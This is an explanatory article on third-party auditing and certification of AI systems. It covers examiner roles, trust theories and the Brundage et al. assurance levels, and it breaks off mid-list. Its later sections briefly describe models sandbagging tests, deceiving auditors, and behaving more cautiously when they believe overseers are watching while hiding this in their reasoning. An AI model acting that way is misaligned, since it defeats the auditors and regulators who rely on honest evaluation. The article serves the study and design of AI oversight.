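# Third-party certification and auditing of AI systems, and how to design systems that outsiders can keep checking

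## Who checks AI systems from outside, and what they check

In third-party certification and auditing, an external examiner checks an AI system and reports whether it does what the developer claims, or whether it meets a law or a published standard. The examiner can be any regulator, certifier or auditor who is independent of both the system's developer and its user. Other industries have long had similar checks. Independent laboratories test toys and electrical goods, accountants audit company books, and aviation authorities approve aircraft designs.

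AI assurance is a young industry. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), more than 524 companies work in Britain's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, but independent third parties make up a fairly small part of it. The UK government describes the worldwide AI assurance industry as growing and worth several billion pounds.

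### An example: software that ranks job applicants

A hypothetical company sells employers a system for screening CVs. The system reads each application, scores it against the job advertisement and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The company licenses the underlying language model from a large AI developer and has added written instructions on what to look for, a filter that removes names and photographs, and a tool that looks up qualifications in a database. It releases an update every month, which may only reword an instruction or may replace the model with a newer one.

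Under the EU AI Act's definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the company that sells the system under its own name is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. The applicant has no contract with the provider and may not know that the software exists.

Each of them would ask an examiner different questions. An applicant would want to know whether the system marked her down for something irrelevant to the job, whether anyone had examined the version that processed her CV, and where to complain. An employer would want to know whether the system finds good candidates for the jobs the employer actually fills, whether the examiner's findings cover the settings the employer has chosen, and what has changed since the examination. A regulator has to look across all the employers, and needs to know whether the system discriminates unlawfully, who is responsible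 if it does, and how to get it corrected or taken off the market.

### First, second and third parties

Practitioners classify checks by who carries them out. The reference vocabulary is *Conformity assessment* (2020), from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write industrial standards. A first-party check is carried out by the organisation that provides the product, a second-party check by somebody with an interest in using it, and a third-party check by somebody who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. The CV company's own tests are first-party, a supermarket chain's trial of the system before buying it is second-party, and a test by a laboratory with no stake in either business is third-party.

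Under this scheme, a consultant whom the provider hires and controls still counts as first-party. ISO/IEC list consumer-protection regulators as second-party examples because they represent users, although most people would think of a government inspector as a clear outsider.

Writers on AI use these terms differently. Suppose the CV company pays an accounting firm to look for bias. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) treats a paid contractor as a second party, because a third party has no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) classes the firm as an "external" auditor and keeps "third-party" for those the company has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) applies "third party" to ostensibly independent bodies engaged specifically to carry out an audit, which would seem to include the firm, and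 notes that journalism and academic research do not conventionally count as audits. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts even another team inside the same company as a second party. Readers who see "third-party audit" in a press release therefore need to find out who hired the auditor and who controlled the work.

### Regulators, certifiers, auditors and accreditors

In an audit, an auditor checks a system or company against stated claims or criteria and reports a conclusion. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a system, process or organisation meets a published standard. Certifiers often use audits as evidence, but an audit can also end without a certificate, with only a report that some claims are true and others are not.

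A maker can also vouch for its own product by issuing a declaration. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, says that declarations generally suit products whose failure would do little harm, or markets where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. EU law likewise assigns conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before sale, either to the provider or to a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for the job.

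Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. Accreditors do not examine AI systems. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation.

| Examiner | What it can demand | What it can conclude | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
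| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it require, such as documents or test results | Whether a product or company breaks the law | Correction, withdrawal from sale, recall or fines, depending on the law |
| Certifier | What the certification scheme and the client's contract require | Whether the product, process or organisation meets the standard, within a stated scope | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal of the certificate |
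| Auditor | What the contract allows, or the law where it mandates the audit | How far the claims hold or the company meets the criteria | Nothing directly; it can qualify its conclusion or report that it saw too little |
| Accreditor | Evidence of how a certifier or auditor works | Whether that body is competent and impartial | Refusal or withdrawal of accreditation |

The remaining term, assurance, causes the most confusion. In its narrow sense, it means the confidence that an examination justifies. An auditor can give a conclusion an assurance level, which states how much confidence it deserves given the auditor's access, time and methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four such levels for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them. The lowest level involves a review of one system, typically over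 a few weeks. The highest, which is not yet feasible, would require auditors to detect deliberate deception by the company.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" only for a check on outcomes that is somewhat punitive and happens mostly after release. It uses "assurance" for a constructive review of both process and outcomes throughout development. Under the definition above, assurance in this sense would count as an audit.

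### Model, system and company

An examiner who "checks the AI" may be checking the model, the system or the company's practices. The model is the trained network that the CV company licenses. The system is what the recruiter uses, which is the model plus the instructions, filter, database tool and settings. The company's practices include who approves an update, what tests come before it, how the company handles complaints and who can open the stored CVs.

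A good result for one of these may not hold for the others. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a part as though it stood for the whole. They describe several forms of this error that also apply to CV screening. The model might score applications fairly while the database tool fails to recognise foreign universities. An examiner might test the standard edition when the largest customer runs a special one, or test the right edition with the wrong settings. Or the product might be well defended against misuse while the applicants' data is stored on a poorly secured server.

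Brundage and colleagues conclude that the company as a whole is the most important thing to examine. That is persuasive for frontier developers, which run many models at once and use some of them only internally. For a small vendor with one product, the system seems a more natural place to start. A certificate about the company can also mislead. Carnahan and Phelps describe certification of a management system as concerning how an organisation runs the parts of its business to meet its objectives. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would therefore be evidence that the CV company has procedures for managing AI, but not that its system ranks women fairly.

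### One examination from start to finish

An audit begins with a claim or a standard. Suppose the CV company hires an auditor to check its claim that its system ranks equally qualified men and women alike. The auditor has to decide what "equally qualified" means and how large a gap in ranking would refute the claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend setting the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone sees results, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to fit them.

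The contract also sets which version of the system, which languages and which kinds of job the audit covers. Carnahan and Phelps use a coffee pot to show the danger of a narrow scope. A standard that covers the cord but omits the heating element will not achieve electrical safety. Likewise, an audit limited to English applications for office jobs gives a Polish warehouse operator nothing to rely on.

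The auditor needs at least enough access to submit CVs and see the scores, and may also ask for logs, training data or the inner workings of the model. In the procedure that Kim and colleagues designed, the examiner collects data, code, models and documentation, and interviews everyone from executives and developers to the staff who use the output and the people it affects.

The auditor might submit thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in signs of the applicant's sex, and repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether the results match. The auditor should also confirm that the tested version is the one employers use.

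Examiners need a scale for grading their findings. Kim and colleagues grade process and outcome separately at each stage of a system's life, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and then give the whole system one of four verdicts, including that the examiner had inadequate access to perform the evaluation. This verdict is useful because it distinguishes systems that examiners could not properly evaluate from those in which they found no fault. The researchers tried the procedure on a document-tagging tool in a large private firm, where they interviewed four people, and a tool for allocating housing assistance in a public agency, where they interviewed seven. Six outside practitioners also commented on the design after a ten-minute presentation. The trials are decent evidence that an examiner can carry out the procedure and find specific problems with it. It is unknown whether the procedure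 improves systems, and the researchers think finding out would require a randomised study over several years. Neither trial included interviews with the people affected by the system, who in the CV case would be the applicants.

The company sees a draft of the report before publication. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and supply missing evidence, with its responses on the record, but not negotiate the conclusion. The company may also fix faults at this stage, in which case the auditor should test again. The final report gives the scope and any exclusions, the assurance level, the conclusions with the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. Under their proposal, the board receives the full report and the public receives a summary.

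Checks can continue after the results are published. A certifier carries out surveillance, ISO/IEC's term for repeated checks that keep a statement of conformity valid, and can renew, suspend or withdraw the certificate. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state its validity conditions, the facts about a system that must stay true for the conclusion to hold. If one condition is that the system still uses its March model, the finding lapses when an update replaces that model in April.

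### Why AI strains methods made for fixed products

Certifiers developed these routines largely for mass-produced goods. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard for water pipes can set the pressure a pipe must withstand and a test for it. US certifiers of radio transmitters take samples from suppliers or the market and check them again. The method works because the units sold should be the same as the unit that passed.

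One difference with the CV system is that nobody wrote down its ranking rule. The model learned its behaviour from a vast body of text, and the company steers it with instructions in ordinary language. An examiner therefore has no complete design to compare the product against, and must infer what it will do from tests and whatever can be learned about its internals.

Its inputs are also open-ended. Applicants upload résumés with career gaps, unfamiliar job titles, pages in two languages and sometimes hidden text meant to sway the software. No set of tests covers all of that, so the value of an examination depends heavily on how closely the examiner's sample resembles real applications.

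The product also changes after sale. The UK government cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, in which approval took six months to a year on average. With monthly updates, the CV system would go through six to twelve versions before such a certificate arrived. Repeating the whole assessment for every update would be wasteful because some changes are trivial, but there is no agreed way to decide which ones are. Under the definitions that the European Commission publishes, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A company that describes its monthly updates in advance might therefore go a long time without making a substantial modification.

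The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, attributes a heavier burden on companies than lawmakers expected to delays in standards and in national arrangements for conformity assessment. There is also a shortage of people to do the checking. The British technology trade body techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that the assurance sector still has no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

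### Where people disagree

The first dispute is whether an examiner's verdict can substitute for an explanation of how a system reaches its outputs. Those who think it can disagree about who the examiner should be. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight because they doubt that most governments can hire the experts or keep pace with the industry. *Addressing the regulatory gap* treats researchers and civil society as vital to examining systems. Others emphasise certification against published standards, government examiners, or holding companies responsible for the harm they cause.

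Examiners and companies disagree over how much access examiners should have. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) acknowledges that companies have reasons to be reluctant, since even someone who can only send queries to a model may be able to extract training data or copy its abilities. It suggests that an auditor who cannot see a model's internals could be given more data or computing power to compensate. It is still unsettled how far this can make up for limited access, how an outsider can confirm that the system being tested is the one in use, and how much re-examination each update needs.

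An auditor who depends on the company for the next contract has a motive to be lenient, but someone has to pay for the audit. Financial auditing has also long had what Brundage and colleagues describe as an expectations gap, in which the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors see their task as more limited. A job applicant who sees a certification mark beside the "apply" button could just as easily assume that it guarantees more than it does.

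## Why people look to an examiner instead of an explanation

The applicant whose CV goes through the screening system has two ways to find out whether to rely on it. Someone could explain to her how it reaches its scores, or someone competent could check it for her. Much research on trust in AI has pursued explanation, in a field called explainability, which covers methods that describe how an AI system reached an output or how it works inside. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, trace a surge of this work to a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted models whose users would "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them.

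Others think that ordinary people don't need such explanations and couldn't use them, and that the examiner matters more. Critics reply that examiners cannot replace understanding, or that checking often reassures people but gives them little information.

### Trusting the arrangements that police AI

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, make a detailed case for relying on an examiner. They point out that most people are "subject to" AI when a bank, an employer or a government office uses it on them, and never choose to use it themselves. An applicant who distrusts CV-screening software still has to apply for jobs, so her distrust doesn't hurt the vendor or give it a reason to improve.

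They then ask whether a standard model of trust, developed to describe colleagues at work, fits the public. In that model, a person judges somebody's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides whether to accept the risk of relying on them, and acts. The applicant cannot complete any of these steps. She cannot judge the software's ability, and since she may not know it exists, she cannot learn from experience with it either. She does not know the risks, and she has no real choice to make. An expert could do better with one system, but nobody has time to assess all the systems that affect their life.

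Sociologists have argued that people in a large society rely on strangers because they believe a wider system keeps those strangers in line. Knowles and Richards apply this idea to AI. They describe trust in "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules that bind organisations building or using AI and the means of enforcing them, which differs from trust in any particular company. They argue that a harmful product is evidence that regulation has failed, as well as evidence against its maker.

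From the sociologist Anthony Giddens they take three dimensions of an institution:

- *Signification* is the shared language of symbols. Patients recognise a doctor by the white coat. In AI it would include an agreed meaning for words such as "fair", so that a figure in a test report means the same to everyone who reads it.
- *Legitimation* is the set of norms that members must follow, which sanctions make visible. If nobody punishes a company for breaking a norm, people stop believing in the norm.
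- *Domination* is power over things and over other people. For AI it would include an auditor's ability to obtain documents and a regulator's ability to take a product off the market.

People trust an institution when these three dimensions fit together. A regulator that could ban CV software would seem arbitrary if it had no agreed measure of fairness, and even a precise measure would seem empty if nobody could enforce it. People also trust power more when the system keeps it in check than when they must rely on the goodwill of whoever holds it. In 2021, Knowles and Richards found AI badly underdeveloped on all three. For example, companies and governments had published many ethical principles but had rarely said how to put them into practice.

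The public sees little of this machinery directly, and mostly judges it by the conduct of the people who represent it. Such conduct is called "facework", a term from the sociologist Erving Goffman's studies of how people live up to the image they present. Knowles and Richards count it as positive facework when a regulator announces that it has found and stopped a harmful system, or when a company shows its certificate and explains how rigorous the certifier was. Negative facework includes hiding failures, a proliferation of companies certifying themselves, and grand talk about what AI will one day do.

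Examiners also need documentation to work from. Laws against discrimination already apply to AI, but they are hard to enforce because the systems are opaque and the people harmed seldom notice. Knowles and Richards therefore want developers to write documentation for outside auditors that ties the recorded facts to legal and ethical requirements. Most existing documentation serves developers and business customers. Knowles and Richards doubt the popular comparison of documentation to nutrition labels, because few members of the public could interpret the contents. In Lancaster University's press release about the research, *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Knowles warns that such documents could end up like terms and conditions, "something no one really reads or understands".

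Knowles and Richards also want a body of precedents, "something akin to case law". Regulators would record why they found particular systems trustworthy or untrustworthy, and later documentation would cite the most similar case and note the differences. The auditor of the CV system has to decide how large a gap between men and women refutes the company's claim. With precedents, she could look up what gap regulators had accepted in an earlier case. Knowles and Richards suggest that leading figures in the field write hypothetical decisions until real ones exist.

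The model explains persuasively why nobody can assess every system personally, but its account of what the public thinks is less well supported. Knowles and Richards argue that public distrust comes from an awareness that safeguards are missing and has little to do with people's inability to understand AI. They base this on theory and offer no measurements of their own.

### Do explanations erode trust?

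The strongest claim is that explaining a system's inner workings to the public is itself negative facework and would erode trust. An explanation of how an AI works may suggest to people that their safety depends on understanding it, just as airline passengers given wiring diagrams at the gate might wonder whether they were supposed to check the wiring.

Most of the evidence points the other way. Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies, selected from 1,305 search results, and found a correlation between explainability and trust of about 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. The correlation is clearly above zero but small, accounting for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

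Experiments with ordinary citizens are closer to the situation Knowles and Richards have in mind. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, tested a mock version of a system used by the Dutch police in two representative surveys, of 717 and 1,005 people. In the first, people trusted the system more and were more likely to follow its recommendation if they got an explanation of the procedure, the rationale or both. An earlier experiment by Grimmelikhuijsen, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, used the cases of a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, and also found that explanations increased trust. FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, lists a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues that confirmed this result but differed from the original on whether accessibility also matters.

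These experiments do not quite settle the matter, because they measured trust in a particular system or decision, whereas Knowles and Richards are concerned with trust in the arrangements around all such systems. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues also suggest that trust may rise because citizens see the government making an effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. Such an effort sounds a lot like facework. If this is why trust rises, Knowles and Richards have the mechanism roughly right but are wrong to class explanations as negative.

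A more serious problem is that explanations can raise trust in systems that do not deserve it. In the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people worked through loan decisions with AI systems of differing quality. Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.22 with an interactive one. Explanations influenced novices the most, while experts' trust was better matched to each system. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people without AI experience who read a text explanation switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and, when the model erred, performed best in the conditions they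 trusted least.

So the claim that explanations erode trust looks wrong in its simple form. A better argument for leaving the assessment to experts, based on the same experiments, is that explanations convince lay people too easily.

### Why people may still need reasons

Powers, Linnyk and colleagues (2023), in *The stuff we swim in*, argue that regulation does less to justify trust in AI than the standard picture assumes. In that picture, a regulator certifies an AI system and makes rules for the company that creates it, and people trust the system because they trust the regulator and the company. Powers and colleagues call this a "fairy-tale model", partly because regulators and companies have their own goals, which may not be good for the people the system affects.

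Powers and colleagues' other main objection to regulation is that it is slow. Governments take a long time to draft and pass a law, and courts may then have to interpret it, while the technology keeps changing. Late rules may also be too strict and block useful products, which favours large companies with the resources to stay ahead. They accept that regulation works when the thing being regulated changes little, and cite a correlation in many countries between compulsory vehicle inspections and the number of road accidents. Their counterexample is CumEx, a share-trading scheme in which investors claimed refunds of tax they had never paid. Regulators found the loopholes only after traders had begun exploiting them.

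They think trust in an AI system depends on culture, knowledge, nature, structural power and technology, and that technology is now changing so fast that it crowds out the rest. They propose modelling this with equations from the physics of many interacting particles. They do not test the model against data, but their practical advice does not depend on the model. They want schools and public programmes to teach people about the uses and ethics of AI, much as everyone, including people who never drove, had to learn some road safety after cars arrived. They also want journalists and academics to act as independent critics.

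They call the current focus on explainable and ethical AI "dangerously misguided", and distinguish giving reasons from proving those reasons reasonable. Suppose the CV system truthfully reports that it marked an applicant down for a two-year career gap. She has a reason, but nobody has shown that it is reasonable. They also appeal to civic dignity, the standing that people have when others treat them as full participants in decisions. On this view, a person can lose some of this dignity when a machine decides her case without her knowledge or consent, even if the decision is right.

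The applicant can also use that reason. If the gap in her CV was maternity leave, she can say so. An audit cannot do this for her, because a system can treat men and women alike on average and still misread her CV.

Knowles and Richards concede much of this. They write that an AI should have no part in making a decision if nobody can explain to the relevant experts how it reaches that decision, so they keep explainability as a tool for the examiner. They also want the public to be able to challenge AI, and they welcome lawsuits as a source of precedents. In their view, a challenger needs a record of who judged the system good enough and why, which a simplified picture of its inner workings would not provide.

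Researchers still disagree about whether the arrangements can work if ordinary people pay no attention to them. Knowles and Richards hope for a public that can live "both unconcerned and unharmed" by AI. Powers and colleagues want citizens who know enough to push back. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), which Powers co-wrote, likewise holds that "discerning users" are vital to effective regulation.

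Knowles and Richards have a partial answer, because the institution they describe goes beyond the triangle to include precedents, visible sanctions and checks on the powerful. They would therefore treat a self-serving regulator as a sign that the institution had broken down. They have less of an answer on speed. Their model also relies on lawsuits, but by their own account people are less likely to sue over algorithmic discrimination because it is so hard to detect, and an applicant rejected without reasons has little to show a lawyer. Giving people the reasons for decisions about them would help them bring the lawsuits that the model depends on.

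### Doubts about auditing itself

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, raised a more basic doubt about whether people learn much from checking. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as checks modelled on the financial audit spread to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power attributes this growth to political demands for accountability and control.

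In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Michael Power argues that auditors often cannot inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's own controls over it. The organisation learns to produce records that are easy to audit, and the audit can then reassure everyone while revealing little about the quality of the work. An auditor of the CV company might confirm that every monthly update has a signed fairness review, but never learn whether any review has caught a problem. This is a difficulty for Knowles and Richards, who rely heavily on documentation.

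*There is no such thing as an audit society*, a reply to Power, argues that medical, forensic and quality audits may have little in common but the name, and that Power avoided this problem by declining to define audit at the outset. The objection has some force for AI. An auditor who submits thousands of paired CVs and compares the scores is testing the product directly, and Power's complaint applies much better to an audit that only checks paperwork. Power himself moderated the thesis in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), concluding that auditing does not inherently subvert value and may add to it.

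The philosopher Onora O'Neill is more interested in whether audits help people trust the right things than in whether they are rituals. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she argues that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed. Polls are little help in placing it well. In a 2007 survey, 90% of Britons generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, but a patient cannot learn from those figures whether her own doctor is reliable. Untrustworthy people also have to hide that they are untrustworthy, so a dishonest company will copy whatever signals an honest one gives, which is a problem for any theory that relies on facework.

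O'Neill thinks accountability should both push institutions to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use, and that many systems fail at one or both. Medical consent forms protect the doctor from liability but are often incomprehensible to the patient. School league tables are easy to read, but only because they assume that exam marks in different subjects are equivalent. She also observes that public trust fell during two or three decades of stricter accountability.

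That last observation is weak evidence, partly by her own standards, since it comes from the polls she distrusts. Something else may also have caused the decline, and she allows that some of it reflects real malpractice. Her point about usable evidence is harder to answer. She rejects "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters", and a careless version of the Knowles and Richards model would be exactly that, with technical documents for auditors and reassurance for everyone else. Knowles and Richards guard against this by counting a certificate as positive facework only if it is based on a genuine audit. They also want regulators to explain what auditors look for and how this relates to the public's worries. To satisfy O'Neill, regulators would also have to explain what the auditors did not check and which systems failed.

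### Medicines, aircraft and company accounts

In the Lancaster press release, Richards compares AI with food, aviation and pharmaceuticals. He says people do not routinely worry about these, because they trust a system that regulates them and punishes breaches. The comparison shows that people can sensibly rely on things they do not understand, as most airline passengers do with jet engines.

Medicines are a weaker comparison than they seem. Patients do not learn the biochemistry, but they do hear about benefits and side effects and can question a doctor or pharmacist, while the job applicant has only a web form. Official approval also does not guarantee trust. O'Neill notes that some parents refused the MMR vaccine, putting their own and others' children at risk of measles.

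Aircraft differ from AI systems mainly in how their failures come to light. When a plane crashes, everyone can see it, and investigators then look for the cause. If CV-screening software wrongly rejects a thousand people, each of them gets the same email as any other rejected applicant, and the regulator may never hear that anything went wrong. Pilots also share their passengers' interest in landing safely, whereas an employer with plenty of good candidates loses little when the software rejects one.

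Company accounts are in some ways the closest match, because the auditor checks the company's claims about itself. But financial reports are mainly for readers with some professional training, and an investor who dislikes what she reads can sell her shares. Even trained readers make mistakes, and O'Neill mentions Enron's auditors and the professionals who entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

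### What each view predicts

If Knowles and Richards are right, visible enforcement should raise trust more than explanation does. Researchers could test this by telling one group that a regulator had withdrawn a biased CV-screening system, giving a second group an explanation of how such systems score applicants, and giving a third group both. They would then measure how much each group trusted the oversight of hiring software in general, which the existing experiments on explanation did not measure. The strong version of the theory predicts that the group given both would trust the oversight less than the group told only about the withdrawal.

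Powers and colleagues should expect certification to work worse for products that change quickly than for stable ones, and regulators to perform better where the public is well informed. The argument about contesting decisions is easier to test. A company could give reasons to a random half of rejected applicants and count how many genuine errors each half got corrected. If the numbers were the same, the practical case for individual reasons would be weaker, though the argument from dignity would still stand.

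If Power's critique is right, audits will improve a company's records more than its products. Researchers could check this by running the same paired-CV test on audited and unaudited vendors, ideally before and after the audits, since better companies may be more willing to hire auditors. If the audited vendors end up with tidier files but gaps between men and women as large as the unaudited vendors', the audits were mostly ritual.

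Applying O'Neill's standard means showing people audit reports on two systems, one sound and one faulty. Useful reports should raise trust in the sound system and lower it in the faulty one. If they raise trust in both systems, they serve only as publicity.

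## The case for private auditors with access to confidential information

Michael Power complained that auditors often check a company's records because they cannot check the work itself. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI to check the work itself, by giving independent experts access to a developer's confidential models, documents and decisions. The experts would then publish conclusions that everyone else could use. The proposal appeared in January 2026 with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit co-founded by Miles Brundage, a former policy chief of OpenAI (Fortune 2026).

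### Why publishing more would not be enough

Brundage and colleagues say companies should publish more than they do, but publication can't replace private auditing, because some of the facts needed to judge whether a model is safe have to stay secret. A full description of the filters that stop a model from helping with a biological weapon would also help people get around them, and details of the model's training would help competitors. Other facts would mean little to most readers. For example, if a company reports that its model failed a hacking test, somebody has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to reveal what the model can do.

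Brundage and colleagues expect secrecy to become a bigger obstacle. Companies may keep some dangerous models for internal use, where customers and academics can't test them. As more products combine several models, outsiders can infer less from the final answer about how the system produced it. More capable models may also give deceptive answers or deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging).

Businesses in other fields already open confidential books to accountants and possible buyers, and hire penetration testers, specialists who try to break into their computers. The AI developer Anthropic gives similar reasoning in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says it cannot publish everything that bears on the safety of its models, so it will let outside evaluators see the material and report on it.

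Another argument is economic. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one and spend less, and buyers cannot tell the two apart. With a credible audit, hospitals choosing a model and insurers pricing its risks could rely on one investigation instead of each attempting their own. Brundage and colleagues also prefer private auditors because no single institution would control AI oversight. Governments would set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors.

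### Four levels of assurance

Each audit report would state which of the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) the audit reached. The costs and dates below are the authors' rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
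| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal signals from the main systems; safety documents, computing records, samples of training data and logs; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any process, decision or relevant person | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments begin soon |
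| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, does limited red-teaming (trying to break the safeguards), and interviews a few key staff. These methods can find abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation. They will miss abilities that only skilled testers can elicit. They will also miss any system the company doesn't mention, because the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access, although it includes the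 model's written reasoning and word probabilities, which they class as grey-box in their appendix.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations, removes the safeguards to see what the underlying model can do, looks for sandbagging, and checks that the tested model is the one in use. She also reads the records of how the company decided to release a model, and asks staff whether decisions are made that way. This should expose carelessness, rules that staff don't follow, and favourable results picked out of a larger set. It would still miss faults in the areas she did not sample, and a training run the company had hidden.

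At AAL-3, auditors can examine everything the company does. Several auditors stay for years, review major decisions as the company makes them, and use automated monitoring to spot changes. Someone other than the company pays them. Brundage and colleagues think this would catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. It would not satisfy someone who believes the company will cheat whenever it can, because the monitoring equipment might be compromised.

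The authors describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" and think the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Several independently chosen teams would inspect the company without warning. Chips would produce signed records of what they run, and auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Other specialists would try to defeat the verification tools. The remaining risks would be evasion methods nobody had thought of and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

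Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They call the levels preliminary sketches, and some of the boundaries do look loose. For example, they don't specify how many systems an AAL-2 auditor must sample.

### From finding mistakes to detecting deception

The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, where auditors stop assuming that the company is honest. An auditor can find an honest company's mistakes by checking its records or repeating its tests. A dishonest company can choose which records the auditor sees, so she has to establish that nothing important is missing.

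Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. It is hard because small acts can have large consequences. An engineer can switch off a safety feature with a simple change or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick.

One partial solution is compute accounting, or tracking what a company's chips have been used for. Suppose the auditor knows how many chips the company has and how long they ran, and the known training runs and customer services account for 95% of that computing. Any hidden training run must then fit within the other 5%. This limits how large a secret model could be, but it would not reveal a stolen copy or a disabled filter. For those, the authors suggest paying rewards to employees who report omissions. They also hope for zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model,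 but these still need too much computing to be practical at this scale.

Financial auditors have often failed to detect deliberate fraud, which gives little reason for optimism that AI auditors will detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an auditing regime must either openly exclude some kinds of deception from its scope or pay for unusually deep access and testing.

The model may also mislead the auditor, even if the company is honest. In January 2026, the authors thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could undermine an audit through very sophisticated scheming. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports August 2026 research by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which found that frontier models behave differently depending on who they believe is talking to them. They gave more cautious answers to people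 they took for AI lab employees. The effects were small on average and far from scheming. But older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do, so the behaviour will be harder for auditors to spot.

### Why audit the company and not one model

At the higher levels, auditors look at the whole company to avoid the abstraction errors described earlier. Brundage and colleagues describe three such errors, apart from findings that go out of date when settings change.

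An auditor may examine only a developer's best-behaved system. Frontier developers also run unfinished versions, research models, previews for partners, custom versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the flagship chatbot is well controlled and never learn about a riskier internal tool.

Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help when other software lets it use tools and carry out many steps. Users have split harmful projects into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Conversely, strong controls around a worrying model may keep the risk low, so testing the model alone would overstate the danger.

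The third error is to mistake good product security for good company security. A developer may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but leave the model's weights on poorly defended servers. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the safeguards. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

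Auditors would examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Hardware records might reveal a large undisclosed training run, and interviews might reveal a habit of skipping necessary steps.

This is a convincing case against judging a company by tests of one model, but it does less to show that anyone can audit a whole company. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, and they say researchers still have to work out how to combine findings about models, hardware and governance into a single assessment of the risk.

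### What outside evaluators did in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to frontier models as any customer. They rarely had more than a few weeks to do an assessment, and they often had only days. Brundage and colleagues describe severe limits on the number of queries, models that changed during a test, and companies that would not promise to keep the test questions out of future training.

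A few evaluators had more access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, using internal test results and descriptions of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three METR staff are among their co-authors, so that classification is not fully independent.

METR published several deeper assessments in 2026:

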